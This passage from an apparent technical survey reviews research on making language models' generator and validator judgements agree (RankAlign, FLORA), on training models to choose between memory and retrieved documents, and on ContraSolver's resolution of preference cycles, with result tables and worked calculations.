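Gemma's generator ranks "fruit" for olives far above "mammal" for poodles, so the olive prompt would win if the two formed a pair. Suppose the validator gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for olives and 0.9 for poodles. With $\beta$ set to 1, the loss is $-\log(0.3/1.2)$, or 1.386. If training raises the probability for olives to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.693 and both verdicts are right, since olives are botanically fruit. Training can reduce the loss further, but the probability for olives cannot exceed 1, so getting the loss below 0.642 requires lowering the probability of "yes" for poodles, even though poodles are mammals.

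The reverse version swaps the roles. The validator's probability of "yes" sets the order, and training raises the generator's probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. These are the results of both versions for Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Training | Correlation | Validator AUROC | Reciprocal rank of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership | None | 76.4 | 97.0 | 19.4 |
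| | Validator towards generator | 94.2 | 93.5 | 22.1 |
| | Generator towards validator | 87.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
| Word substitution | None | 58.4 | 86.1 | 17.9 |
| | Validator towards generator | 76.6 | 87.0 | 0.02 |
| | Generator towards validator | 47.1 | 72.4 | 19.2 |

The word substitution task is to decide whether one word can replace another in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. The last column shows the average score for how highly the generator ranks correct answers among all possible next tokens. A correct answer scores 100 if it ranks first, 50 if second and 1 if hundredth.

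On word substitution, the main version raised the correlation by 18 points but almost eliminated correct answers from the generator's likely outputs. Their average score fell from 17.9, equivalent to every correct answer ranking between fifth and sixth, to 0.02, equivalent to a rank of about 5,000. (The paper's text gives 0.2, which would still mean a rank of about 500.) Incorrect candidates became just as improbable, so the candidates could keep their order while the generator stopped favouring any of them. The loss was meant to change the validator, but it also changed the generator because both roles use the same weights.

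The validator can fail in a similar way, by rejecting correct answers. On TriviaQA, where every candidate in the test was correct, Llama-3.2-3B accepted all of them before training but only 5% afterwards, even though the correlation rose from 13.0 to 70.0. The instruction-tuned version of the model went from accepting 64.3% to accepting none, while its correlation rose from 19.3 to 65.4. A correlation doesn't change when every validator score shifts by the same amount, so a high one doesn't rule out a model that answers "no" to everything. A developer who uses only the ranking could ignore the shift, but it could give wrong answers to users who ask yes-or-no questions.

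The main version raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across all models and tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as mild, which is fair for category membership but not for every result on word substitution and trivia.

They suggest that the main version produces higher correlations because the generator is better calibrated, whereas the ability to judge answers comes largely from later training. But a better-calibrated generator isn't necessarily more accurate than the validator. On category membership, the validator was already very accurate, and training the generator towards it more than doubled the reciprocal rank of correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, this reverse version raised the reciprocal rank from 9.7 to 49.6, while the validator's AUROC stayed at 95.9. It also raised the correlation from 78.5 to 93.5, close to the main version's 95.0. These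 results support Rodriguez and colleagues' suggestion that the best direction may depend on which role is more accurate.

Adding a reference model to the loss had a neutral to negative effect overall, according to the paper. It helped Gemma on trivia, where reciprocal rank fell from 52.8 to 45.4 during training with the reference model and to 9.6 without it. The correlation was also higher with the reference model. But the addition did not help on word substitution, and it made Llama's generator worse on trivia.

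The gains in agreement carried over to some new cases. When the test used no word from the training set, the correlation on category membership still rose from 75.9 to 93.3. With an unusual validator prompt that began "Deep down in your bones", it rose from 53.6 to 76.6. The gains carried over less reliably to other tasks. Training Gemma on trivia lowered its correlation on category membership by 20.3 points.

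Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a version of Li and colleagues' training on their own data. On word substitution, Gemma's consistency rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, while its correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0. They conclude that consistency is a limited measure of the gap. But they measured consistency by asking the model for an answer and counting how often the validator said "yes", without the randomness that Li and colleagues had added. Some of the near-perfect scores may therefore come from models that had learned to say "yes" to every answer.

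### Why a rare answer can be right

Some disagreement between the two rankings may be harmless, as in the poodle example. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this objection into a method called FLORA in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. In their example, a model is asked to name a noble gas. The seven noble gases include helium and oganesson, a synthetic element that few texts mention. A good validator should accept both, but a good generator would name helium more often. The probability a generator assigns to an answer depends on both whether the answer is right and how often people say it.

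To separate word frequency from truth, FLORA also prompts the model for an incorrect answer. A common word is more likely than a rare one under both prompts, so dividing one probability by the other should cancel the effect of frequency and leave something closer to a judgement of truth.

The paper proves a version of this for an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are right. A belief state marks every possible answer right or wrong, and the agent gives each state a probability. The validator's probability $p_V(y)$ for an answer $y$ is the total probability of the states that mark $y$ right. To produce a correct answer, the agent draws a state at random and chooses among the answers it marks right, or among those it marks wrong to produce an incorrect one.

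Let $m(y)$ be the average chance that the agent chooses $y$ as its correct answer, over the states that mark $y$ right. Let $m'(y)$ be the average chance that it chooses $y$ as its incorrect answer, over the states that mark $y$ wrong. The probabilities of giving $y$ under the two requests are then

$$
p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,m(y), \qquad p_{G'}(y) = \big(1-p_V(y)\big)\,m'(y)
$$

and dividing the first by the second gives the theorem:

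$$
\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{m'(y)}{m(y)}
$$

The left side is the validator's odds that $y$ is correct. The residual term $r$ compares how likely the agent is to give $y$ as a wrong answer with how likely it is to give $y$ as a right one. If only frequency matters, the two are equal and $r$ is 1.

In a hypothetical example, an agent is 90% sure that oganesson is a noble gas and 10% sure that hydrogen is. Under either request, it often mentions hydrogen but seldom mentions oganesson.

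| | Oganesson | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is a noble gas | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being chosen when it fits the request | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer | 0.0045 | 0.03 |
| Probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer | 0.0005 | 0.27 |
| Ratio of the last two | 9 | 0.11 |
| Validator's odds | 9 | 0.11 |

The agent names hydrogen almost seven times as often as oganesson, although it rates hydrogen as probably wrong. Its generator and validator rank the two elements in opposite orders, which looks like a contradiction, but the agent is perfectly consistent by construction. The corrected ratio ranks the elements in the same order as the validator.

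The method cannot calculate $r$ for a real model, so it assumes that $r$ is 1. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable but admit that it is hard to check. The assumption is probably false for noble gases, because a correct answer competes with six other noble gases and an incorrect one with more than a hundred other elements. If $r$ is not 1 but is the same for every candidate answer to a question, the assumption shifts all their log-scores equally and changes neither their ranking nor a correlation within that question.

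The correction can fail when $r$ differs between candidates, which could happen because a model asked for a wrong answer might favour tempting mistakes, or absurd ones. It is least reliable when the model is least sure, because a smaller difference in $r$ can then reverse the ranking. In the example, the two values of $r$ would have to differ by a factor of more than 81 to do so. If the model were only 60% sure about oganesson and 40% sure about hydrogen, any factor above 2.25 would be enough.

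The theorem also assumes that the agent never gives an answer that its current belief state rules out. Language models can break this assumption, for example by stating a date that they would reject on checking. The theorem describes the relationship that a consistent model should satisfy, and FLORA trains real models towards it.

### Training on the corrected score

FLORA moves the generator towards the validator, the direction of RankAlign's reverse version. It takes two candidate answers to the same question, and the one that the validator scores higher by a set margin becomes the winner, $y_+$. The preference loss is

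$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_+) - s(y_-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)
$$

A cheaper variant replaces $p_{G'}(y)$ with the probability that the model writes $y$ after no prompt at all.

Suppose a model's validator prefers oganesson to hydrogen. The model writes oganesson with probability 0.002 when the prompt asks for a correct answer and 0.001 when it asks for an incorrect one, a ratio of 2. For hydrogen, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, a ratio of 3. The corrected ranking therefore puts hydrogen first, contrary to the validator, and the loss is $-\log(2/5)$, or 0.916. If training changes oganesson's probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0005 and hydrogen's to 0.05 and 0.05, the ratios become 6 and 1, and the loss falls to 0.154. Without the correction, the loss would still be 2.87, and training would keep raising oganesson's probability relative to hydrogen's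 until oganesson became the more likely answer.

The corrected ranking is now right, but when asked for a noble gas, the model is still about 17 times as likely to name hydrogen as oganesson. As with DPO, a small loss does not ensure that the model's most likely answer is correct.

Two further loss terms use gold labels. One raises the probability of answers labelled correct, and the other trains the validator to give the right verdict. FLORA also uses labels to filter the preference pairs, dropping any pair whose winner is labelled incorrect or whose loser is labelled correct. This keeps the generator from learning validator errors that the labels reveal. FLORA can include unlabelled pairs, but it relies on far more external supervision than Li and colleagues' consistency training.

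The source of the labels differs by task. For IFEval, whose prompts set checkable constraints such as a minimum number of words, GPT-4o mini wrote some responses that followed the instructions and some that broke them, and the labels came from rules and a language-model judge. For HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, several models wrote solutions, and unit tests determined the labels. The third task asks for examples of a category, such as furniture. Its data come mainly from lists published by psychologists, with wrong answers from GPT-5.

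### How much of the gap the correction closes

Before training anything, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues rescored the same candidate answers with each correction. The table gives the generator's AUROC, then its correlation with the validator. The coding results are for Gemma-4-31B, and the others are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Generator's score | Instructions | Coding | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 57.5 / 16.3 | 65.7 / 34.1 | 66.9 / 31.5 |
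| Corrected by the probability without a prompt | 81.0 / 44.0 | 72.9 / 22.4 | 77.7 / 50.0 |
| Corrected by asking for an incorrect answer | 64.5 / 25.3 | 71.1 / 38.5 | 81.2 / 48.0 |

Every row uses the same model weights, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in the score. Both corrections raised AUROC on all three tasks. The correction that needs less compute lowered the correlation on coding from 34.1 to 22.4, contrary to the paper's statement that both corrections raised it on every task.

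After FLORA's training, the same models reached AUROCs of 85.1 on instructions, 94.2 on coding and 92.5 on categories. The correction alone therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the total improvement on instructions, more than half on categories and about a quarter on coding. That share of the apparent gap came from using raw probability to measure what the generator treats as correct. Earlier estimates of the gap may have the same problem, including the almost zero probability of generating "Volvo Buses" in *Inside-Out*.

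The next table compares FLORA with other kinds of training on three models, again giving AUROC and then correlation. Each task uses the correction that worked best for the untrained model, and the FLORA column shows the variant with the higher AUROC.

| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 |
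| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 |
| Coding, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| Coding, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

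The "labels only" column shows how much of FLORA's gain comes from gold labels. In five of the six rows, adding the validator's preferences raised AUROC by another 4 to 11 points. For Qwen on coding, labels alone outperformed FLORA by 5 points. FLORA clearly outperforms RankAlign on instructions and on coding with Gemma, but the two are practically equal on categories.

Gemma's correlation on coding rose from 22.4 to 76.3, but the 22.4 comes from the correction that gave the untrained model its lowest correlation. The other correction gave 38.5, and the rise from there is still about 38 points. The choice of correction matters in training too. On instructions, the variant that asks for incorrect answers left Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 60.8, well below the untrained model's, and the theory doesn't predict which variant will work on a new task. The instruction test had only 20 prompts and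 the category test only ten categories, so small differences mean little.

In an ablation, the researchers removed the correction during training but kept it when scoring the results. AUROC fell by 6.6 points on instructions, 6.3 on coding and 1.6 on categories. The correlation fell by 16 points on coding but by less than two on each of the other tasks, so most of the agreement on those tasks did not depend on training with the corrected score.

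FLORA avoided the damage to the validator that RankAlign caused on trivia. On coding, the variant that prompts for incorrect answers raised the validator's accuracy from 71.4% to 88.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 78.3% for Qwen. Much of this gain probably came from the labelled verdicts, since training on labels alone produced 79.6% for Gemma and 78.6% for Qwen. On categories, accuracy fell by about two points for Gemma and less than one for Qwen, within the margin of error.

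All these results concern how models score a fixed set of candidate answers, most of which other models or people wrote. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues say the results do not show any effect on the answer a model gives when it picks the most probable token at each step. FLORA could therefore improve a model's ranking of noble gases even if the model still answers "hydrogen".

The method also treats every answer as either right or wrong, and its measures need many candidate answers for each question. Most questions in RankAlign's datasets have too few, so FLORA has not been tested on the trivia questions where consistency training did worst. If a model gives a false birth date a high probability and then rejects it, word frequency is unlikely to be the reason, because no day of the year is much more common in text than the others. The correction would therefore probably change little for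 birth dates.

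## Choosing between memory and retrieved documents

A memory-context conflict arises when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model recalls. Either source can be wrong, and training can make the model favour one of them. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to favour the document. Llama-2-7B-chat then gave the document's answer to 94.92% of test questions, up from 46.00%. But the researchers had falsified all the test documents and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. DPA-RAG would have labelled documents that misled the model in this way as harmful.

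### Rewarding the document's answer

To create a conflict, the researchers take a question, a passage and an answer from Natural Questions. They then replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name of the same type.

Before any training, the researchers tested whether models could answer from either memory or a retrieved document. They gave each model a falsified passage and a choice of the substituted answer, the original answer or "None of the above". Llama-2-7B and its chat version assigned almost equal probabilities to the substituted and original answers. Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, favoured the substituted answer but still gave the original a probability of about 0.25. The researchers conclude that the models can answer from both sources and only need to learn which to use.

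This test is fairly weak. The options include the original answer, so the model doesn't have to recall it. A model guessing between two plausible names would also assign them similar probabilities. The later restriction to questions the model answers correctly without a passage provides better evidence that it remembers the original answer.

For a response $y$, the main part of the reward is

$$
r(y) = \begin{cases} +\alpha_0 & \text{if } y \text{ contains only the substituted answer} \\ -\alpha_1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains neither answer} \\ -\alpha_0 & \text{if } y \text{ contains the original answer} \end{cases}
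$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are positive constants. A further penalty, with weight $\alpha_2$, discourages drift from the starting model, and another discourages endless repetition. The model trains on its own sampled responses by reinforcement learning.

The result behind DPO shows what this objective favours. If the repetition penalty plays no part, the best policy changes the odds between a response $y_s$ with the substituted answer and a response $y_o$ with the original to

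$$
\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi(y_o)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_o)} \cdot e^{2\alpha_0/\alpha_2}
$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, the odds grow by a factor of about 55. If the two responses start out equally likely, the document's answer ends up with 98% of their combined probability. If the original starts out 1,000 times as likely, the document's answer ends up with only 5%. This contradicts the paper's theorem, which treats the drift penalty as having no effect on the best policy. But it supports the researchers' broader view that training strengthens an ability the model already has. A 1.3-billion-parameter model reached only 24.04%, and Llama-2-7B made little progress until it began to sample the documents' answers.

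The table gives the percentage of responses that contain the document's false answer. The opinion prompt presents the passage as somebody's statement, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the document's answer.

| Model | Plain instruction | Opinion prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Trustworthy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.16 | 20.32 | 92.34 | 82.93 |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.80 | 50.80 | 93.14 | 91.22 |
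| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.00 | 62.17 | 92.42 | 94.92 |

Results on new data were mixed. ConflictQA contains more coherent passages, written by a language model to contradict what models remember. On its two sets of questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 71.43% to 81.19% and from 59.96% to 69.17%. Llama-2-7B-chat, the best model on Natural Questions, fell from 74.06% to 66.14% and from 73.53% to 64.87%. (The paper's table repeats the 66.14% for Vicuna, although the text reports that Vicuna improved, so that entry is probably a copying error.)

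The main side effect was a drop in Llama-2-7B-chat's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 21.68 to 17.13. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score further, to 14.10, and reduced the model's replies to bare answers, whereas reinforcement learning preserved its full sentences.

### What the reward presupposes

Zhang, Shi and colleagues emphasise that the model learns "without explicit supervision on how to respond", which is true in the sense that nobody writes responses for it to imitate. The reward still requires the dataset's answer, the substitute and a rule about which of them to prefer. The method therefore avoids the work of writing demonstrations, but the choice of source comes entirely from outside the model.

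The rule assumes that the document is right. The researchers define a trustworthy model as one that answers from the document and disregards its memory. This suits an assistant that must apply a company's current refund policy, even if the model remembers an older one. For a question about the world, however, the rule penalises the model for stating a fact it knows when the document contradicts it. Training also includes the unaltered passages, but their answers are correct, so they do not teach the model to reject a false passage.

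A model that points out the conflict by reporting the document's claim and adding the original answer still receives the same penalty, $-\alpha_0$, as one that ignores the document. GPT-4 often responded this way. With the opinion prompt, 89.71% of its responses contained the document's answer, yet its memorisation ratio, which is meant to measure reliance on memory, was 84.14%. These figures are compatible only if the ratio counts responses with both answers as memory. A user might well prefer such a response to one that repeats the false answer without comment.

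The researchers tested for side effects on six general benchmarks, none of which pairs questions with misleading documents. They did not test whether the model follows documents it should reject, an error that their main test counts as success.

### Preference pairs that favour the document

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) teach the same preference with DPO. They collect facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, have GPT-4 write a passage about each, and replace the key names with false ones. They then use templates to write the preferred response from the false facts and the rejected response from the true ones. In one example, the passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the model should answer "Željko Komšić" rather than "Charles III". Neither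 response comes from the model being trained, and only the subject's popularity suggests that the model knows the true fact.

On questions that depend on a single fact, Qwen2-7B gave the document's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% after. It gave its original answer 43.3% of the time before training and 11.6% after. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate of document answers only to 24.8%, so the contrast with a rejected response seems to matter. In the experiments by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

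All three datasets that Bi and colleagues use to measure faithfulness score answers that match the altered context as correct. They judge untrained models by the same standard. GPT-4o followed the false passages on only 12.1% of single-fact questions and gave the true answer on 56.7%. They count this as poor faithfulness, but it would count as resistance to misinformation if the true answers were scored as correct. They also report that training did not harm performance on TruthfulQA, but its questions come without documents, so it doesn't test whether the trained model follows false ones.

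Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, try to teach a model to use a document that contains an answer and to rely on memory when no document does. Each prompt has four documents from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people have marked whether a passage answers a question. In a conflicting context, one document gives an answer that differs from the model's own. In an irrelevant context, no document answers the question, though two of the four are on related topics.

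KnowPO first fine-tunes the model on these contexts, then uses DPO with pairs that target two errors:

| Context | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The document's | The model's own, given without documents |
| Conflicting | The document's | Another name from the context, chosen by GPT-4 |
| Irrelevant | The model's own | A name from the context, chosen by GPT-4 |

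Unlike Context-DPO, KnowPO penalises some cases of excessive reliance on documents, and the researchers report an improvement of more than 37% over earlier methods. But KnowPO selects by relevance rather than truth, so a relevant but false document still overrides the model's own answer. The researchers state that neither the document's answer nor the model's has to be correct, and GPT-4 invents some of the conflicting answers.

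A model can also be wrong to rely on its memory. In one of the paper's examples, a model has learned that Joe Biden is the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US election. If a document names Kamala Harris, KnowPO trains the model to answer "Harris". If the documents only discuss the 1968 election, it trains the model to answer "Biden", which was already out of date. This teaches the model to ignore irrelevant documents, but it also rewards the model for stating an old fact with no sign of doubt.

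### One policy, two sets of conflicts

Suppose that in each of 100 conflicts, exactly one source is right. An untrained model follows the document half the time, regardless of whether it is correct, and training then makes the model follow it every time. These are the expected numbers of questions:

| | 80 documents correct | 40 documents correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before training | 50 | 50 |
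| Right answers after training | 80 | 40 |
| False documents followed before training | 10 | 30 |
| False documents followed after training | 20 | 60 |

The same trained model gains 30 right answers on the first set and loses ten on the second, so training appears to correct an overreliance on memory in one case and cause a new fault in the other. Even on the first set, the model follows twice as many false documents as before. A test that measures only faithfulness to documents would give it 100% on both sets.

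If a share $d$ of the documents is correct and the model follows a share $f$ of them without regard to their truth, its accuracy is

$$
fd + (1-f)(1-d)
$$

Raising $f$ changes this at a rate of $2d - 1$, so more trust in documents helps only when more than half of them are right.

When a model's memory conflicts with documents from real searches, memory may be right close to half the time. In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. Memory and documents led to conflicting answers on 19.2% of the questions. The documents were right in 52.6% of these conflicts, and memory in 47.4%.

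*Memory vs. Context?* adds that a model's measured tendency to rely on memory or documents may not be stable. Across 31 models, larger ones generally relied more on memory, but changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3. A developer who measures a model's trust in documents with one prompt can easily misjudge how much training needs to increase it.

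### The task and the strength of a memory

Even a false document can be the right source if the user asks what it claims. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) examined this by keeping the facts constant and changing the task. They identified each model's answer from memory by asking in several ways, then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. Some tasks required an answer from the passage alone, some from memory alone, and some required the model to report both.

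GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring both the passage and its own memory. On tasks that required memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. On tasks that required the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Adding an explanation of the contradiction to the passage generally helped the models on passage-only tasks but hurt them on memory-only tasks. Sun and colleagues did not test Context-DPO or similar training, but training a model to trust passages more in general would probably involve the same trade-off.

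They also found that GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 against 0.90). In one case, the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for a toothache. The judge marked a response based on that passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though the response matched the expected answer. A judge with this bias would understate how often a model follows false documents.

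The strength of a memory also affects whether a model follows a document that contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five recent models on 450 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how firmly a model holds a fact. When a contradicting sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 99.1% of the time. When the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn, the rate was 95.3% for the least popular subjects and 71.7% for the most popular. GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 showed similar declines, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

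Resisting a contradicting document is useful only if the model's memory is right. There is some evidence that Llama 4 Maverick resists more often when its memory is right. It adopted the contradicting sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference. A fact's popularity is an imperfect guide to whether memory can be trusted, since even a well-known fact, such as the name of a candidate, can change after training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the link between a country's frequency in text and reliance on memory also disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen enough text to store rare facts firmly too.

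Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. For some current models, a developer who knows which source the model should use may be able to say so in the prompt instead of training a permanent preference, but cases where nobody knows in advance are harder.

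### Deciding case by case

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, built a system called BRIDGE for such cases. It can follow memory, follow the documents, combine them or refuse to answer. An allocator, a separate model based on Llama-3-8B, reads the question and divides 100% of the weight between memory and documents. BRIDGE then gathers more evidence from both, sending more queries to the source with more weight, and calculates a trust score for each:

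$$
T_{\text{doc}} = w_{\text{doc}}\,[d + (1-m)], \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = w_{\text{mem}}\,[m + (1-d)]
$$

Here $w_{\text{doc}}$ and $w_{\text{mem}}$ are the allocator's weights, $d$ measures how well newly retrieved text matches the original documents, and $m$ measures how well newly generated text matches the original statement from memory.

Suppose the two sources disagree, with $d$ at 0.9 and $m$ at 0.3. If documents get 80% of the weight, they score 1.28 and memory scores 0.08. BRIDGE follows the documents because their score exceeds its threshold of 1.1. If memory gets 80% instead, both score 0.32, which is too low for either source, and BRIDGE refuses. The allocator's weights can therefore change the outcome even when the evidence is the same.

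The allocator learns by reinforcement learning, mainly from a reward for leaning towards the correct source. It also learns by imitating example analyses from DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI reasoning model. How the researchers constructed each question determines which source counts as correct. Questions that should favour memory come from Natural Questions and have answers without dates, while questions that should favour documents concern facts that changed or appeared after February 2023. The allocator could therefore do well by recognising questions about recent events, without assessing what the model knows. In most questions, the "memory" is a passage written by GPT-4-turbo and placed in the prompt, so the experiments mostly test a choice between two texts rather than a model's own recall.

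With GPT-3.5 as the generator, BRIDGE answered 77.90% of the test questions correctly, compared with 66.39% for the best alternative. Much of the lead comes from the roughly 30% of questions where the correct response is to refuse. BRIDGE got half of these right, while its results on the other types were similar to those of the best existing methods. However, BRIDGE also refused some questions it should have answered. On ConflictBank, where the memory passage was always correct, it answered 75.31% of questions correctly and refused the other 24.69%.

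BRIDGE avoids the reversal seen in the invented example, while simpler methods do not. Dai and colleagues compared them on RealtimeQA, which contains news that the model could not have learned in training, and on a version of HotpotQA with false documents planted in it. These are the exact-match scores with GPT-3.5:

| Method | Recent news | Planted false documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.50 | 44.40 |
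| Prompt that favours documents (OPIN) | 76.25 | 23.47 |
| Method that favours memory (USC) | 26.25 | 70.70 |
| Astute RAG | 74.03 | 43.43 |
| BRIDGE | 78.48 | 72.16 |

Astute RAG, the method of Wang and colleagues, requires no training. The model writes a passage from memory, or declines if it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives that passage along with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source, and sorts them into groups whose contents agree. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable. In one example, the model's own passage wrongly names Zachary Levi as the actor who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, while four retrieved documents name Jason Lee. The model assigns 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and answers correctly.

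With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of conflicts. Its overall accuracy on four datasets was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% without documents. The method uses no gold labels, so the improvement depends on the model's own judgement of which source is reliable.

That judgement seems to require a capable model. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, Astute RAG scored only 0.1 points higher than a simpler method that switches between answering with and without documents. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Astute RAG raised Qwen 72B's score on the planted documents from 61.61 to 66.35 but did not help GPT-3.5. If false documents easily mislead a model when it answers, they may also mislead it when it compares them with its memory.

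## Training on the model's own rankings, once and in repeated rounds

Astute RAG uses a model's judgement to settle one question at a time and leaves its weights unchanged. Other methods train the model on its own judgements, so a mistaken judgement can affect later answers and, if training is repeated, later judgements too. ContraSolver, from 2024, trains once on a model's rankings of its own responses. It raised the share of positive text in Llama-2-7B-chat's film reviews from 52.7% to 87.2%. Self-rewarding methods repeat the ranking and training over several rounds. They have made models much better at following instructions but have shown little sign of improving factual recall. When researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer, long training runs could end with the model giving the same final answer to almost every problem.

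### Cycles in a model's preferences

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a single reward, so a model's preferences should place all the responses to a prompt in one order. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) found in *ContraSolver* that language models often violate this by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These contradictions are among the judge's own preferences, whereas consistency training addresses disagreement between a generator and a validator.

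For each prompt, the model writes ten responses under differently worded instructions, some of which are meant to produce poor answers. The researchers remove near-duplicates, and the model compares the remaining responses in pairs. It compares each pair in both orders because models can favour whichever response has a particular label. Averaging the results gives a confidence for each preference. The researchers treat the responses as points in a graph and draw an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beats. A contradiction is then a cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point.

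Suppose the model prefers A to B with confidence 0.9, B to C with 0.8, and C to A with 0.55. ContraSolver first builds a maximum spanning tree, the set of preferences with the highest total confidence that connects all the responses without forming a loop. Here the tree contains A over B and B over C. ContraSolver then checks the remaining preferences, starting with the weakest. Preferring C to A would complete a cycle, so the method marks that preference as wrong and uses the other two as training pairs for DPO. In a larger graph, it next adds the strongest remaining preference between two responses whose order is not yet determined, and repeats both steps until no preferences remain to be checked.

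ContraSolver doesn't train on "A over C" in this example. Learning the other two preferences should lead the language model to prefer A to C, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict. The odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C multiply to 36 to 1, so a consistent judge would prefer A to C with a probability of 97%, while the language model gave it 45%.

However, the weakest verdict may be correct. If the true order is C, A, B, the model's only mistake was its fairly confident preference for B over C. ContraSolver would train on that mistake, discard the correct verdict that C beats A, and rank the best response last. Zhang, Yin and Wan acknowledge that the reliability of confident preferences "has not been scientifically validated".

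Their results give the premise mixed support. The table shows the percentage of responses that were safe on SafeEdit, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and the percentage of film-review continuations that were positive.

| Training pairs | Safe: Llama-2-7B-chat | Safe: Vicuna-7B | Positive: Llama-2-7B-chat | Positive: Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67 | 13.78 | 52.7 | 60.2 |
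| Random | 56.22 | 21.78 | 79.5 | 65.1 |
| Most confident | 62.96 | 14.42 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| ContraSolver | 68.37 | 26.74 | 87.2 | 72.1 |

On SafeEdit, Vicuna's most confident pairs worked much worse than random ones. They may have been too easy for the model to learn anything from, so the result doesn't prove their labels were wrong.

The model itself labelled all the pairs in the table, so the random pairs show how much self-labelling achieves without any search for contradictions. On film reviews, Llama gained 26.8 points from random pairs and 34.5 from ContraSolver, while Vicuna gained less than half as much from random pairs as from ContraSolver. On SafeEdit, random pairs didn't help Llama at all. Selecting pairs from cycles did better than either alternative in every column.

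After training, the share of SafeEdit inputs with a contradiction fell from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama and from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna. These figures don't show that either model ranks new responses more consistently, because Zhang, Yin and Wan measured contradictions on the training inputs, using the same responses from which they had built the pairs. They also don't report contradiction rates after training on random or highly confident pairs, which would help show whether resolving contradictions caused the improvement. On film reviews, where Llama improved most, its contradiction rate fell only from 22.1% to 19.7%.

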